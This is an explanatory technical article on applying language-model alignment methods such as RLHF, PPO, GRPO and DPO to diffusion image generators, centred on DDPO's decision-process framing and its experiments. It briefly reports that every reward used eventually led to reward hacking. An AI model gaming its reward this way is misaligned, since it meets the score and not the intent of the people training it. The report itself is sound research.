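# Aligning image diffusion models with methods made for language models

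## What does aligning a language model involve, and how does a diffusion model make an image?

A diffusion model makes an image by starting from random noise and removing the noise in many small steps. A language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Both first learn to imitate very large collections of pictures or text, but a model that imitates well does not always do what its users ask. Alignment is further training that brings the model closer to doing what they ask. Researchers developed the main methods on language models and began to adapt them to image generators in 2023. Work on image generators is still a much smaller field. The survey *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (Liu, Shao and colleagues, 2024, updated since) reports that 93.5% of the alignment studies counted on Google Scholar in January 2026 dealt with language models and 6.5% with diffusion models.

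### The recipe for language models

Right after imitation training (pre-training), a language model does little besides continue text. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), the base version of Llama 3.1 405B continued the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with the right name, followed by text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the Gregorian calendar.

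The usual remedy is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version that OpenAI used to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. The first step was supervised fine-tuning. Contractors wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them.

Next comes a reward model, a network that takes a prompt $c$ and an output $x$ and returns a single number $r(c,x)$. For some 33,000 prompts the contractors ranked between four and nine outputs, and each ranking breaks down into pairs with a winner $x^w$ and a loser $x^l$. The training assumes that the difference between two scores fixes the chance that a person prefers one output to the other (the Bradley-Terry model), and it minimises

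$$-\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r(c,x^w) - r(c,x^l)\big)\right], \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

A lead of 1 point means a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 3 points means 95%. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change these chances. The scores are only a rough measure of what people prefer. Contractors agreed with each other only about 73% of the time, and reward models predicted the choices of people who hadn't contributed to the training data with about 70% accuracy.

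In the last stage, which needs no human labelling, the language model answers 31,000 new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. Contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. Developers now do more than this after pre-training. Lambert lists RLHF alongside instruction tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which replaces the reward model with a check, such as whether the answer to a mathematics problem is correct.

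### The objective and its ideal result

If the last stage chased the reward alone, the model would drift towards odd outputs that the reward model happens to overrate. The standard objective therefore charges for drift:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_\theta}\left[r(c,x)\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\left(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\mathrm{ref}}\right).$$

Here $p_\theta$ is the model in training and $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from before reinforcement learning. The KL divergence is the average of $\log\,(p_\theta(x|c)/p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x|c))$ over outputs from $p_\theta$. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they become more different. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty on this divergence. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty: it keeps the model in the region where the reward model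 is accurate, and it preserves variety in the answers, because the model may otherwise collapse onto a few high-scoring ones.

This objective has an exact solution, the tilted distribution:

$$p^*(x|c) = \frac{1}{Z(c)}\; p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x|c)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(c,x)}{\beta}\right).$$

The ideal model multiplies each output's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, then divides by $Z(c)$ so that the probabilities sum to 1. Suppose the original model gives answer A 90% of the time and answer B 10%, and the reward is 0 for A and 1 for B. The ideal model gives B about 23% of the time with $\beta = 1$ and about 86% with $\beta = 0.25$. An output that the original model could never produce remains impossible, however high its reward.

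These two formulas hold whether $x$ is text or an image. With images, the difficulty is in computing the terms and reaching the solution.

### States, actions and three training methods

Text consists of discrete tokens, so gradients cannot pass from the score back through the chosen words to the model's weights. Rafailov and colleagues say this is why the field turned to reinforcement learning, which needs only samples and their scores.

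A small example illustrates the terms of reinforcement learning. A user writes "Name a colour", and the model writes "dark", then "blue", then an end marker. The *state* $s$ is the prompt plus the tokens so far. The *action* $a$ is the next token. The *policy* $p_\theta(a|s)$ is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, which here is the language model. The *transition* is the step to the next state. It only appends the chosen token, so it is deterministic, and all the randomness is in the choice of token. The *reward* is zero after "dark" and "blue", and is the reward model's score after the end marker.

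A policy gradient method samples actions and then adjusts the weights along

$$\mathbb{E}\left[A \, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(a|s)\right],$$

where the advantage $A$ measures how much better the action turned out than expected. Actions with a positive advantage become more likely, and the others less so. Sampling is expensive, so one would like to take several training steps on each batch, but Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, found that doing so naively often produces destructively large updates. Their method, PPO, tracks the importance ratio $\rho = p_\theta(a|s) / p_{\mathrm{old}}(a|s)$, which compares the updated policy with the one that produced the sample, and maximises

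$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min\big(\rho A,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\delta,\, 1+\delta)\, A\big)\right].$$

With $\delta = 0.2$, raising a good action's probability by more than 20% does not increase the value of this formula any further. If a bad action has become more likely, the minimum keeps the full penalty, so the update can still correct the mistake. Clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82 on seven simulated robot tasks, scaled so that a random policy scored 0 and the best run scored 1. Without clipping or any other restraint, the average was −0.39, which was negative because of a very low score on one task. The policies chose continuous movements from a Gaussian distribution, so the method worked with continuous actions before anyone used it to train chatbots.

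PPO usually estimates the advantage with a second network, which predicts the reward to expect from each state. For a language model this network is typically about as large as the model itself. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO, Group Relative Policy Optimization, to do without it. The model writes a group of $G$ answers to the same question, and each answer's advantage is its reward relative to the group:

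$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

If four answers receive rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1, their advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. In the basic version, every token of an answer receives the same advantage, whether or not it contributed to the result. The method then applies PPO's clipped formula, averages it over tokens and answers, and subtracts the KL penalty as a separate term. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 answers per question. The answers need to differ, because identical answers receive equal rewards and so give no information about how to update the model.

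Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) drops both the reward model and the sampling. Rafailov and colleagues solved the tilted distribution for the reward, which gives $r(c,x) = \beta \log\,(p^*(x|c)/p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x|c)) + \beta \log Z(c)$. The preference model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the $Z(c)$ term, which nobody can compute in practice, cancels. What remains is a loss on pairs:

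$$-\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{p_\theta(x^w|c)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x^w|c)} - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(x^l|c)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x^l|c)}\right)\right].$$

Minimising the loss raises the probability of the preferred output relative to the rejected one, with the largest effect on pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round. The formula requires the probability of a finished output, which for a language model can be computed with little computation as the product of the token probabilities.

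### From noise to image

The training of a diffusion model begins by spoiling pictures. Take an image $x_0$ and draw random noise $\epsilon$, one number from a standard normal distribution for every value in the image. Then mix them:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\; x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\; \epsilon.$$

Time $t$ runs from 0 (the finished image) to 1 (pure noise), while $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from 1 to nearly 0. A network $\epsilon_\theta$ takes the noisy image $x_t$, the time $t$ and the prompt $c$, and learns to predict the noise $\epsilon$ by minimising the squared error $\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c)\|^2$. This is the simplified loss that *Reinforcement Learning-driven Diffusion Models* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives for the standard diffusion model, with time rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

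Generation runs the other way, from $t=1$ to $t=0$. The sampler draws pure noise and takes a series of denoising steps, each from a time $t$ to a slightly earlier time $s$:

$$p_\theta(x_s | x_t, c) = \mathcal{N}\big(\mu_\theta(x_t,t,c),\; \Sigma_\theta(x_t,t,c)\big).$$

The network's noise prediction determines the mean $\mu_\theta$, the point where the slightly cleaner image should lie. The sampler then draws that image from a Gaussian (a bell curve) centered on this point. One image takes dozens to hundreds of such steps, according to *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026). The chain of intermediate images is called the trajectory. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes the process as coarse-to-fine, with structure emerging before detail.

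Adding fresh noise at each step is optional. A trained diffusion model also defines a smooth path from noise to image, which a sampler can follow by solving an ordinary differential equation (ODE), without adding noise. Sampling with noise follows a stochastic differential equation (SDE). Lai and colleagues show that the two equations give the same distribution of images at every time $t$, although individual trajectories differ.

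Flow matching models take the smooth path as their starting point. In the formulation that *Step Back to Move Forward* (2026) uses, the mixture is a straight line,

$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,\epsilon,$$

and the network $v_\theta$ learns the velocity along it, which is $\epsilon - x_0$. To generate, the sampler starts at $t=1$ and repeatedly steps against the velocity: $x_{t-\Delta t} = x_t - \Delta t\; v_\theta(x_t,t,c)$. Consider one pixel with value 0.8 in the image and −0.4 in the noise. Halfway along it stands at 0.2, its velocity is −1.2, and a single backward step of 0.5 recovers 0.8 exactly. A real model cannot jump like this, because many different images could have led to the same noisy one, and the network predicts the average velocity over all of them. Far from the finished image that average is vague, so the sampler moves a little, asks for a new prediction and moves again. Flow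 models normally run without added noise. The starting noise and the prompt then fix the finished image completely, which makes this a deterministic sampler.

Most text-to-image models add and remove noise in a latent space instead of working directly on pixels. An encoder first compresses each picture into a smaller array of numbers, and a decoder turns the finished array back into a picture. Liu, Shao and colleagues credit latent diffusion with making text-to-image models practical, because earlier systems that worked directly on pixels took a lot of computation to run. A reward model that takes pictures as input can be used only after the decoder has produced one.

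The other feature is classifier-free guidance, a way to strengthen the prompt's influence. The sampler runs the network with the prompt and again with an empty prompt $\varnothing$, and exaggerates the difference:

$$\hat v = v_\theta(x_t,t,\varnothing) + w\,\big[v_\theta(x_t,t,c) - v_\theta(x_t,t,\varnothing)\big].$$

Setting $w=1$ gives the ordinary prediction. Larger values make the image match the prompt more closely but usually reduce variety. Guidance doubles the number of network evaluations per step, and the resulting images come from a somewhat different distribution than the one the network learned.

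### What alignment means for images

In aligning language models, Ouyang and colleagues aimed for outputs that are helpful, honest and harmless. Work on images usually aims more narrowly for pictures that fit the prompt, look good and appeal to people. Liu, Shao and colleagues define the problem in these terms, as technically plausible images that miss part of a complex description or an artistic nuance.

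To measure preference and visual quality, Ma and colleagues list PickScore, ImageReward and HPSv2, reward models trained on human judgements of images. For what they call compositional reasoning, they list GenEval and TIFA, which test whether a picture contains what the prompt describes, such as the right number of objects in the right colours. The only other task they list is faster generation. They don't list harmlessness, and safety training for image generators has developed largely as a separate line of work.

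### From reward weighting to GRPO

Lee and colleagues made an early attempt in 2023. According to Liu, Shao and colleagues, Lee's team generated images, scored them with a reward model and fine-tuned the generator on those images, weighting each by its score. They kept some of the original training loss to limit overfitting, much as Ouyang and colleagues had mixed pre-training data into reinforcement learning to preserve older skills. The method uses only finished images and has to approximate their probability. DDPO, by Black and colleagues, instead treats each denoising step as an action with its own probability and applies policy gradients to the whole chain. DPOK, by Fan and colleagues, is similar and includes a KL penalty. A version of DPO for diffusion models followed, and the developers of Stable Diffusion 3 used it to train their large base models.

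Since 2025, a main line of work has applied variants of GRPO to flow matching models. Liu, He and Li count more than 200 papers since the middle of that year, and *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats Flow-GRPO as the baseline for the whole family. *GARDO* (2025), itself built on GRPO, reports that recent methods have had more success with GRPO than earlier ones had with PPO or with REINFORCE, the plainest policy gradient method. The enthusiasm is partly explained by large gains on benchmarks. In figures collected by Ma and colleagues, Flow-GRPO raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium from 0.63 to 0.95 on GenEval and from 0.59 to 0.92 on a test of writing legible text in images, with a separately trained model for each test.

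## Can removing noise be treated as a series of decisions, as writing words is?

*Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) treats each denoising step as one decision, just as each token is one decision when a language model writes. The paper introduced DDPO (denoising diffusion policy optimization), and Flow-GRPO and its relatives build on this approach. Bachman and Precup had applied reinforcement learning to step-by-step image generation in 2015, before diffusion models were widely used, and Fan and Lee derived a policy gradient for diffusion models earlier in 2023. Fan and Lee rewarded only resemblance to the training data, whereas DDPO accepts any reward that assigns a numerical score to a finished image.

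### Two decision processes side by side

The states, actions, transitions and rewards introduced earlier, together with a distribution of starting states, make up a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the current state contains everything from the past that affects what happens next. In this section $t$ counts whole steps, from $T$ (pure noise) down to 0 (the finished image), so $x_{t-1}$ is the image one step cleaner than $x_t$. Dividing $t$ by $T$ gives the earlier scale from 1 to 0.

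| | Writing text | Removing noise |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The prompt | The prompt, the step number $T$ and random noise $x_T$ |
| State | The prompt and the tokens so far | The prompt, the step number and the current noisy image: $(c, t, x_t)$ |
| Action | The next token | The next, slightly cleaner image $x_{t-1}$ |
| Policy | A probability for every token in the vocabulary | The Gaussian $p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)$ |
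| Transition | Append the token (deterministic) | Replace $x_t$ with $x_{t-1}$ and lower $t$ by 1 (deterministic) |
| Reward | The score of the finished text, at the last token | The score of the finished image, $r(c, x_0)$, at the last step |
| End | An end marker or the maximum length | After $T$ steps |

The text column follows *Hista and Numca* (2026), which gives the usual definition for language models, and the image column follows DDPO. Researchers still use DDPO's definition. *Optimizing Visual Generative Models via Distribution-wise Rewards* (2026) uses the same states and actions for flow matching models, and *dFlowGRPO* (2026) describes starting from Gaussian noise and giving a single reward at the end as common practice. When training includes a KL penalty, implementations often apply it at every step, so only the score itself comes at the end.

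It may seem odd to call the image transitions deterministic when the sampler adds fresh noise at every step. The noise belongs to the policy. The sampler computes a mean, draws an image from the Gaussian around it, and that draw is the action. As with text, all the randomness is in the choice of action, and the next state is simply the image that came out. One could instead call the mean the action and treat the noise as something that happens to it afterwards. The policy would then make no random choice, and a policy gradient would have no log-probability to work with. (A deterministic sampler causes the same trouble, since it adds no noise at all.)

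Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, described text generation and denoising in one notation and found that some theory carries over from text to images. They studied the Q-function, which gives the total reward to expect from taking an action in a state and acting optimally from then on. For text, they proved that reward functions and optimal Q-functions correspond one-to-one. The proof works backwards from the finished text and requires that the process never return to an earlier state. Denoising meets this requirement because the step number always falls, and much the same proof works for images.

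They used the text result to explain how DPO, which learns only from comparisons of whole answers, can still learn something about individual tokens. In one example, they altered a correct summary of a post about a job offer, changing the salary from $38,000 to $250,000 and the job from entry level to management. A model trained with DPO gave the altered words low implied rewards, while the rewards for the rest of the summary barely changed. The evidence is a handful of examples from one 2.8-billion-parameter model, and for images the paper gives a proof but no matching experiment.

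### One past or many

When a language model writes, the state has to include all the text so far. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) gives the example of a text that has reached the word "brown", which alone would not give the model enough information to continue. The state therefore grows with every action until it fills the context window. In image diffusion, each step replaces the state with a new image of the same size. The earlier images can be discarded because the network takes only the current image, the step number and the prompt as input.

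When a language model writes, each partial text has only one possible previous state, which is the same text without its last token. The possible texts therefore form a tree, with the prompt as the root and a new branch for every token, and two branches never meet. When a diffusion model removes noise, any noisier image could in principle have led to the current one, because each step samples from a Gaussian, which has some density everywhere. For most of those noisier images, though, the density is negligible.

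Bengio, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Flow Network based Generative Models for Non-Iterative Diverse Candidate Generation*, examined what happens when branches merge. Their main case was molecules, which a model can assemble from the same parts in many different orders. They wanted a model that generates each molecule $x$ with probability proportional to its reward $R(x)$. A method that treats the process as a tree instead produces

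$$\pi(x) = \frac{n(x)\,R(x)}{\sum_{x'} n(x')\,R(x')},$$

where $n(x)$ is the number of action sequences that end in $x$. If two molecules have equal rewards but one has six possible orders of assembly and the other has one, the first appears six times as often. Larger molecules usually have more orders of assembly, so the bias grows rapidly with size.

A partial text has a single parent only because it is written left to right. Diffusion language models start from a row of blanks and can fill them in any order, so "dark blue" can arise from "dark" or from "blue". *Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion LLMs with Entropy-Guided Step Selection and Stepwise Advantages* (Kunde, Doudi and colleagues, 2026) describes these models in almost the same terms as the image column of the table. The state is the partly filled text, and the action is the next, fuller version.

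DDPO avoids the bias that Bengio and colleagues found, because it only tries to raise the average reward. That average is the same whether one takes it over finished images or over the trajectories that lead to them. But merging paths make it hard to say how probable a particular image is. For a text, one multiplies the token probabilities along its only path. For an image, one has to add up the contributions of every trajectory that could have ended there:

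$$p_\theta(x_0|c) = \int p_\theta(x_{0:T}|c)\; dx_{1:T}.$$

Here $x_{0:T}$ is the whole trajectory, from the finished image $x_0$ to the noise $x_T$. Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a large image model, and DDPO's derivation avoids the need to compute it.

The processes also differ because a language model cannot change a token it has already written, while a denoising step rewrites every number in the image. A late step could therefore in principle change anything, although in practice the early steps settle most of the layout.

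Finally, a language model decides when to stop, and training can make its answers longer or shorter. The user of a diffusion model picks the number of steps in advance, and no action ends the process early. Writing a text of 1,000 tokens takes 1,000 decisions that each add one token, while making an image with the 50 steps that Black and colleagues used takes 50 decisions that each set every number in the array at once.

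### How large is the space of all images?

The state space can be called "the set of all images" if "image" is understood very broadly. The lecture notes *Diffusion Models and Reinforcement Learning* define both the states and the actions as points in $\mathbb{R}^d$, the space of all lists of $d$ real numbers. This space contains finished photographs, pure noise and every partly formed picture in between, and nearly all of its points look like noise. The step number is also part of the state, because the network should handle the same image differently at different steps. With 40 steps left, it should treat most of the speckle in an image as noise, but with one step left, it should keep most of the speckle as texture.

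The numbers involved are enormous. A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 values (three per pixel), and with 8 bits each value has 256 possible levels. That allows

$$256^{786{,}432} \approx 10^{1{,}893{,}917}$$

different images. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are "only" $50{,}000^{1{,}000} \approx 10^{4{,}699}$ texts of 1,000 tokens. A text would have to run to about 403,000 tokens before the number of possible texts matched the number of possible images.

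Stable Diffusion v1 removes noise from a latent array of 64 × 64 × 4 = 16,384 numbers, 48 times fewer than the image's pixel values. Mathematically, these are real numbers, so there are infinitely many possible arrays. A computer that stores each number in 16 bits can represent at most about $10^{78{,}913}$ of them.

Writing text and removing noise from images both involve far too many possible states to enumerate, so size does not distinguish the two problems. Dynamic programming, the exact method for small decision processes, is infeasible for both because it computes a value for every state. Policy gradients avoid this problem in both cases by working from samples.

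The more important difference is that images vary continuously and have distances between them. A language model chooses from a list of tokens and can compute the probability of every one. No token lies halfway between "dark" and "blue", and tokens with neighbouring numbers in the vocabulary may be unrelated. A small enough change to an image, however, gives nearly the same picture. Under the Gaussian policy, the density of an action depends on its squared distance from the mean, so an update that makes one next image more likely does the same for images close to it.

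Continuity also has drawbacks. The possible actions can't be listed one by one, and any exact image has a probability density instead of a probability. The numerical distance between two images is also only a rough guide to the differences people notice. Moving a photograph of a striped shirt sideways by one pixel changes many values, but hardly anyone would see it.

### DDPO's two gradient estimators

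The aim is to maximise the average reward of finished images,

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{c,\; x_0 \sim p_\theta(x_0|c)}\big[r(c,x_0)\big].$$

The probability of $x_0$ is out of reach, but the probability of a whole trajectory is not. It is a product of known Gaussians:

$$p_\theta(x_{0:T}|c) = \mathcal{N}(x_T;\, 0, I)\; \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_\theta(x_{t-1}|x_t,c).$$

So one writes the average reward as an average over trajectories and differentiates that. For a given prompt, the identity $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$ turns the gradient back into an average, which sampling can estimate:

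$$\nabla_\theta J = \int r(c,x_0)\, \nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(x_{0:T}|c)\; dx_{0:T} = \mathbb{E}\big[r(c,x_0)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{0:T}|c)\big].$$

The logarithm turns the product into a sum. The starting noise does not depend on the model's weights, so its term has zero gradient, and the deterministic transitions contribute no terms of their own. What remains is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}\big[\,r(c,x_0)\; \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t-1}|x_t,c)\big].$$

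Black and colleagues call this estimator DDPO$_{\mathrm{SF}}$, for "score function". It is REINFORCE applied to denoising steps. (Their printed sum starts at $t=0$, which would call for an image after the finished one. The version here uses the indexing of Miao, Kothawade and colleagues (2024), in *Subject-driven Text-to-Image Generation via Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, who give the reward at $t=1$, for the action that produces $x_0$.)

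Each term is easy to compute. For a Gaussian with mean $\mu_\theta$ and a fixed variance $\sigma_t^2$,

$$\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t-1}|x_t,c) = -\frac{1}{2\sigma_t^2}\; \nabla_\theta\, \big\|x_{t-1} - \mu_\theta(x_t,t,c)\big\|^2.$$

The trajectory counts as fixed data, and the gradient passes only through the mean. A positive reward moves the mean towards the image that the sampler drew, and a negative reward moves it away. Ordinary diffusion training also minimises a squared error, but its target comes from a real picture and no reward weights the error. Since no gradient has to pass through the reward, the reward can be any function that returns a number, such as file size.

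This formula is valid only for trajectories that the current weights produced, so each batch allows a single update. To get several updates from a batch, DDPO's other estimator, DDPO$_{\mathrm{IS}}$ (for "importance sampling"), multiplies every term by an importance ratio:

$$\nabla_\theta J \approx \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{old}}\left[\,r(c,x_0) \sum_{t=1}^{T} \rho_t\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t-1}|x_t,c)\right], \qquad \rho_t = \frac{p_\theta(x_{t-1}|x_t,c)}{p_{\mathrm{old}}(x_{t-1}|x_t,c)}.$$

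Before the first update, all the ratios equal 1 and the two estimators agree. Afterwards, DDPO$_{\mathrm{IS}}$ is an approximation. The ratio $\rho_t$ corrects for the change in the model's probability of taking that one action, but not for the change in its probability of reaching $x_t$ or of continuing in the same way. An exact correction would multiply the ratios along the whole trajectory, but such products soon vary widely between trajectories, since even fifty ratios of 1.01 multiply to 1.64. PPO uses the same approximation for a language model's tokens. Black and colleagues also adopt PPO's clipping, with a far narrower range of 0.0001.

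In practice, the method normalises the reward by subtracting a running average for each prompt and dividing by a running standard deviation. Suppose that the reward is the negative of the file size, and that three images for one prompt take up 80, 100 and 120 kilobytes. The raw rewards of −80, −100 and −120 would move the model away from all three. If the average and standard deviation are calculated from these three images alone, the normalised rewards are about +1.2, 0 and −1.2. Subtracting a constant such as this average changes the noise in the gradient estimate but not its expected value, because $\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta$ averages to zero over the policy's own actions. GRPO later normalised rewards in much the same way within a group of outputs, and both methods apply a single normalised reward to every step of a trajectory.

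### Treating the whole image as one action

Dividing generation into steps is optional for text as well. *CPGD* (2025) distinguishes a token-level process from a response-level one, in which the entire answer is a single action. The choice matters little for a language model, which can compute the probability of a whole answer. It matters much more for a diffusion model, because the step-level process needs only Gaussian densities, whereas the one-action version needs the probability of the finished image.

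Reward-weighted regression takes the one-action view. The state is the prompt, the action is the image $x_0$, and earlier images in the trajectory play no part. Training alternates between generating a set of images and fitting the model to them with the ordinary denoising loss, in which each image has the weight

$$w(c,x_0) = \frac{1}{Z}\exp\!\left(\frac{r(c,x_0)}{\beta}\right).$$

This is the same factor that appears in the tilted distribution. If the fitting step maximised the exact log-probability of the weighted images, a perfect fit to samples from the original model would give the tilted distribution after one round, and each further round would apply the factor again. But the denoising loss comes from a bound on the log-probability. Black (2023), in *Training diffusion models with reinforcement learning*, a shorter account for general readers, points out that the method is therefore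 approximate in two ways, because the weighting would maximise the reward only approximately even with exact probabilities, and the probabilities are not exact.

Black and colleagues tested this method and a simpler variant that keeps the best tenth of the images for each prompt and weights them equally. They classify the 2023 method from Lee's team as a single round of reward-weighted regression.

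### What DDPO did in practice

The main experiments started from Stable Diffusion v1.4, an image generator whose weights anyone can download. Black and colleagues trained only its denoising network and did not change the text encoder or the image encoder and decoder. In each round they generated 256 images, using 50 denoising steps per image. They then updated the network once with DDPO$_{\mathrm{SF}}$ or four times with DDPO$_{\mathrm{IS}}$.

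"Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning" used file size as a reward because captions rarely mention it, so a user cannot request it in a prompt. One task was to make the image as small as possible after JPEG compression, and another was to make it as large as possible. Both drew prompts from a list of 398 animals. A third task used the LAION aesthetics predictor, a small model trained on 176,000 human ratings of images, with prompts from a list of 45 common animals.

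DDPO reached clearly higher rewards than reward-weighted regression on all three tasks for the same number of scored images. DDPO$_{\mathrm{IS}}$ did slightly better than DDPO$_{\mathrm{SF}}$, probably because it made more updates. The two weighting schemes for reward-weighted regression performed about equally well.

The comparison was not quite even, because DDPO collected new images after every 256 samples and reward-weighted regression only after every 10,000. Black and colleagues tested reward-weighted regression with different intervals, keeping the number of updates constant. Collecting images more often improved results up to a point and then worsened them, and no interval matched DDPO's final performance.

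The results are good evidence that DDPO learns more from each scored image, which matters when scoring takes a lot of time or money, but they do not establish the same advantage per unit of computation. For every 10,000 images, reward-weighted regression made 400 updates on batches of 128, or 51,200 training examples if each image contributes one noise level at a time. DDPO trained on all 50 steps of every image, or 500,000 examples.

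Models trained to make image files smaller removed backgrounds and smoothed what was left. Training on the aesthetic reward turned naturalistic animals into drawings, often sparse ones in black and white. For the prompt "wolf", the average aesthetic score over 50 images rose from 5.95 to 6.63 after 20,000 scored images. Universal guidance, which uses the scorer's gradient to steer each image during generation instead of training the model, reached 6.14 and took almost two minutes per image instead of four seconds. Black later noted that the aesthetic scorer had contained an error. The scores are therefore poor evidence about human taste, but the comparison between training methods is still informative because every method used the same faulty scorer. All of the rewards led to reward hacking when training continued for long enough.

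Black and colleagues used classifier-free guidance at a strength of 5. When they trained only the prediction that uses the prompt, the results deteriorated rapidly after the first round. They suspected that the fixed guidance strength no longer suited the changed network, and that each round therefore trained on worse images than the last. They solved this by applying the same guidance during training as during sampling. In a test with the simpler form of reward-weighted regression, this made no difference in a single round of training but was essential over several rounds.

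A separate experiment compared DDPO with DPOK on four prompts, such as "a green colored rabbit" and "four wolves in the park". DDPO scored higher throughout, even though it trained one model for all four prompts and DPOK trained a separate model for each. The DPOK scores came from the DPOK paper, and the experiment did not fully reproduce that paper's training settings. DDPO also had no KL penalty, so the methods differed in more than how they computed the gradient.

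The last reward measured how well a picture matched its prompt. LLaVA, a model that takes an image and writes text about it, described each picture, and a text-similarity measure called BERTScore compared the description with the prompt, so no human labelling was needed. The prompts combined the 45 animals with three activities: riding a bike, playing chess and washing dishes. During training, the images became much more faithful to the prompts, but also more cartoon-like, which nobody had intended. Black and colleagues suggest that the original training data may show animals in such scenes mostly as cartoons, or that LLaVA may recognise simple drawings more easily.

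Some of these prompts, including "a dolphin riding a bike", began with a success rate of zero. Training on such a prompt alone would probably have achieved nothing, because rewards give no direction for improvement when every attempt fails. Black and colleagues attribute the later success to learning from other prompts. This fits how the model works, since it uses the same weights for all prompts, and training on other animals riding bikes can raise the chance of a first success with the dolphin. The model may also have been able to produce such images from the start, but too rarely for any to appear in the samples.

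The effects of training extended to prompts outside the training set. For the model trained with the aesthetic reward, Black and colleagues measured scores on 38 new animals and 50 everyday objects, such as a toaster and a coffee cup. Scores rose nearly as much for the new animals as for those used in training, but less for the objects. The researchers compare this to language models, whose answers in other languages also improve after instruction training almost entirely in English. The model trained for prompt alignment produced convincing pictures of "a capybara washing dishes" and even "a duck taking an exam", an activity absent from its training prompts, but the evidence for that model is sample images without measured scores.

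## What changes when each decision is a Gaussian draw instead of a choice of token?

DDPO uses the same policy gradient as language models do, but its probabilities come from a Gaussian instead of a list of tokens. Each denoising step makes one draw:

$$x_{t-1} = \mu_\theta(x_t,t,c) + \sigma_t\,\xi, \qquad \xi \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I).$$

Here $t$ still counts whole steps down to 0. The network determines the mean, and the noise schedule (the list of noise levels that the sampler passes through) determines the standard deviation $\sigma_t$. The company Hugging Face (2023) published DDPO code that credits Kevin Black, the method's first author. It computes the spread as

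$$\sigma_t^2 = \eta^2\; \frac{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}}{1-\bar\alpha_t}\left(1 - \frac{\bar\alpha_t}{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\right),$$

which contains no network output at all. The user sets the constant $\eta$. With $\eta = 0$ the sampler adds no noise and the density no longer exists. DDPO and DPOK both use $\eta = 1$ by default, according to Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Stochastic Policy Geometry for Few-Step Flow Reinforcement Learning*.

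The log-probability of the draw is a scaled squared distance plus a constant:

$$\log p_\theta(x_{t-1}|x_t,c) = -\frac{\|x_{t-1}-\mu_\theta(x_t,t,c)\|^2}{2\sigma_t^2} - \frac{D}{2}\log(2\pi\sigma_t^2).$$

$D$ is the number of values in the array, which is 16,384 for Stable Diffusion v1. Training affects only the distance.

### What an update can change

A language model computes a score $z_b$ for every token $b$ and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, $p(b) = e^{z_b} / \sum_{b'} e^{z_{b'}}$. When it samples token $a$, the derivative of $\log p(a)$ is $1-p(a)$ with respect to the token's own score and $-p(b)$ with respect to the score of any other token $b$. Suppose "dark" has probability 60%, "blue" 30% and "crimson" 10%, and the model samples "crimson". The derivatives are −0.6, −0.3 and +0.9. If the answer earns a high reward, the update raises the score of "crimson"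 and lowers the scores of the other two, whether or not the words are related.

For the Gaussian, the derivative with respect to the mean is

$$\nabla_{\mu} \log p_\theta(x_{t-1}|x_t,c) = \frac{x_{t-1}-\mu_\theta}{\sigma_t^2} = \frac{\xi}{\sigma_t}.$$

Each update therefore moves the mean along the noise that the sampler drew. Most of those 16,384 random values had nothing to do with the score, so only an average over many images gives a useful direction.

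The softmax derivatives always lie between −1 and 1, and they shrink as one token's probability approaches 1, so sampling a token that already has a probability of 99.9% changes almost nothing. The outcome of a Gaussian draw is never certain, and the Gaussian's derivative grows as $\sigma_t$ shrinks, so steps near the finished image tend to dominate training. *GRPO-Guard* (Wang, Liang et al., 2025) measured gradients in Flow-GRPO that differed by a factor of about 20 between steps, with the largest at the lowest noise levels.

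The two policies also allow differently shaped probability distributions. A token policy can split its probability between "red" and "blue" with nothing in between, and training can then shift all of it to one word. A Gaussian has a single peak, and training can't change the width of that peak here. This restricts a single step far more than the whole process. A little noise can tip an unfinished picture towards one of two layouts. Each step's mean depends on the result of the previous step, so later steps can turn that slight difference into two quite different images.

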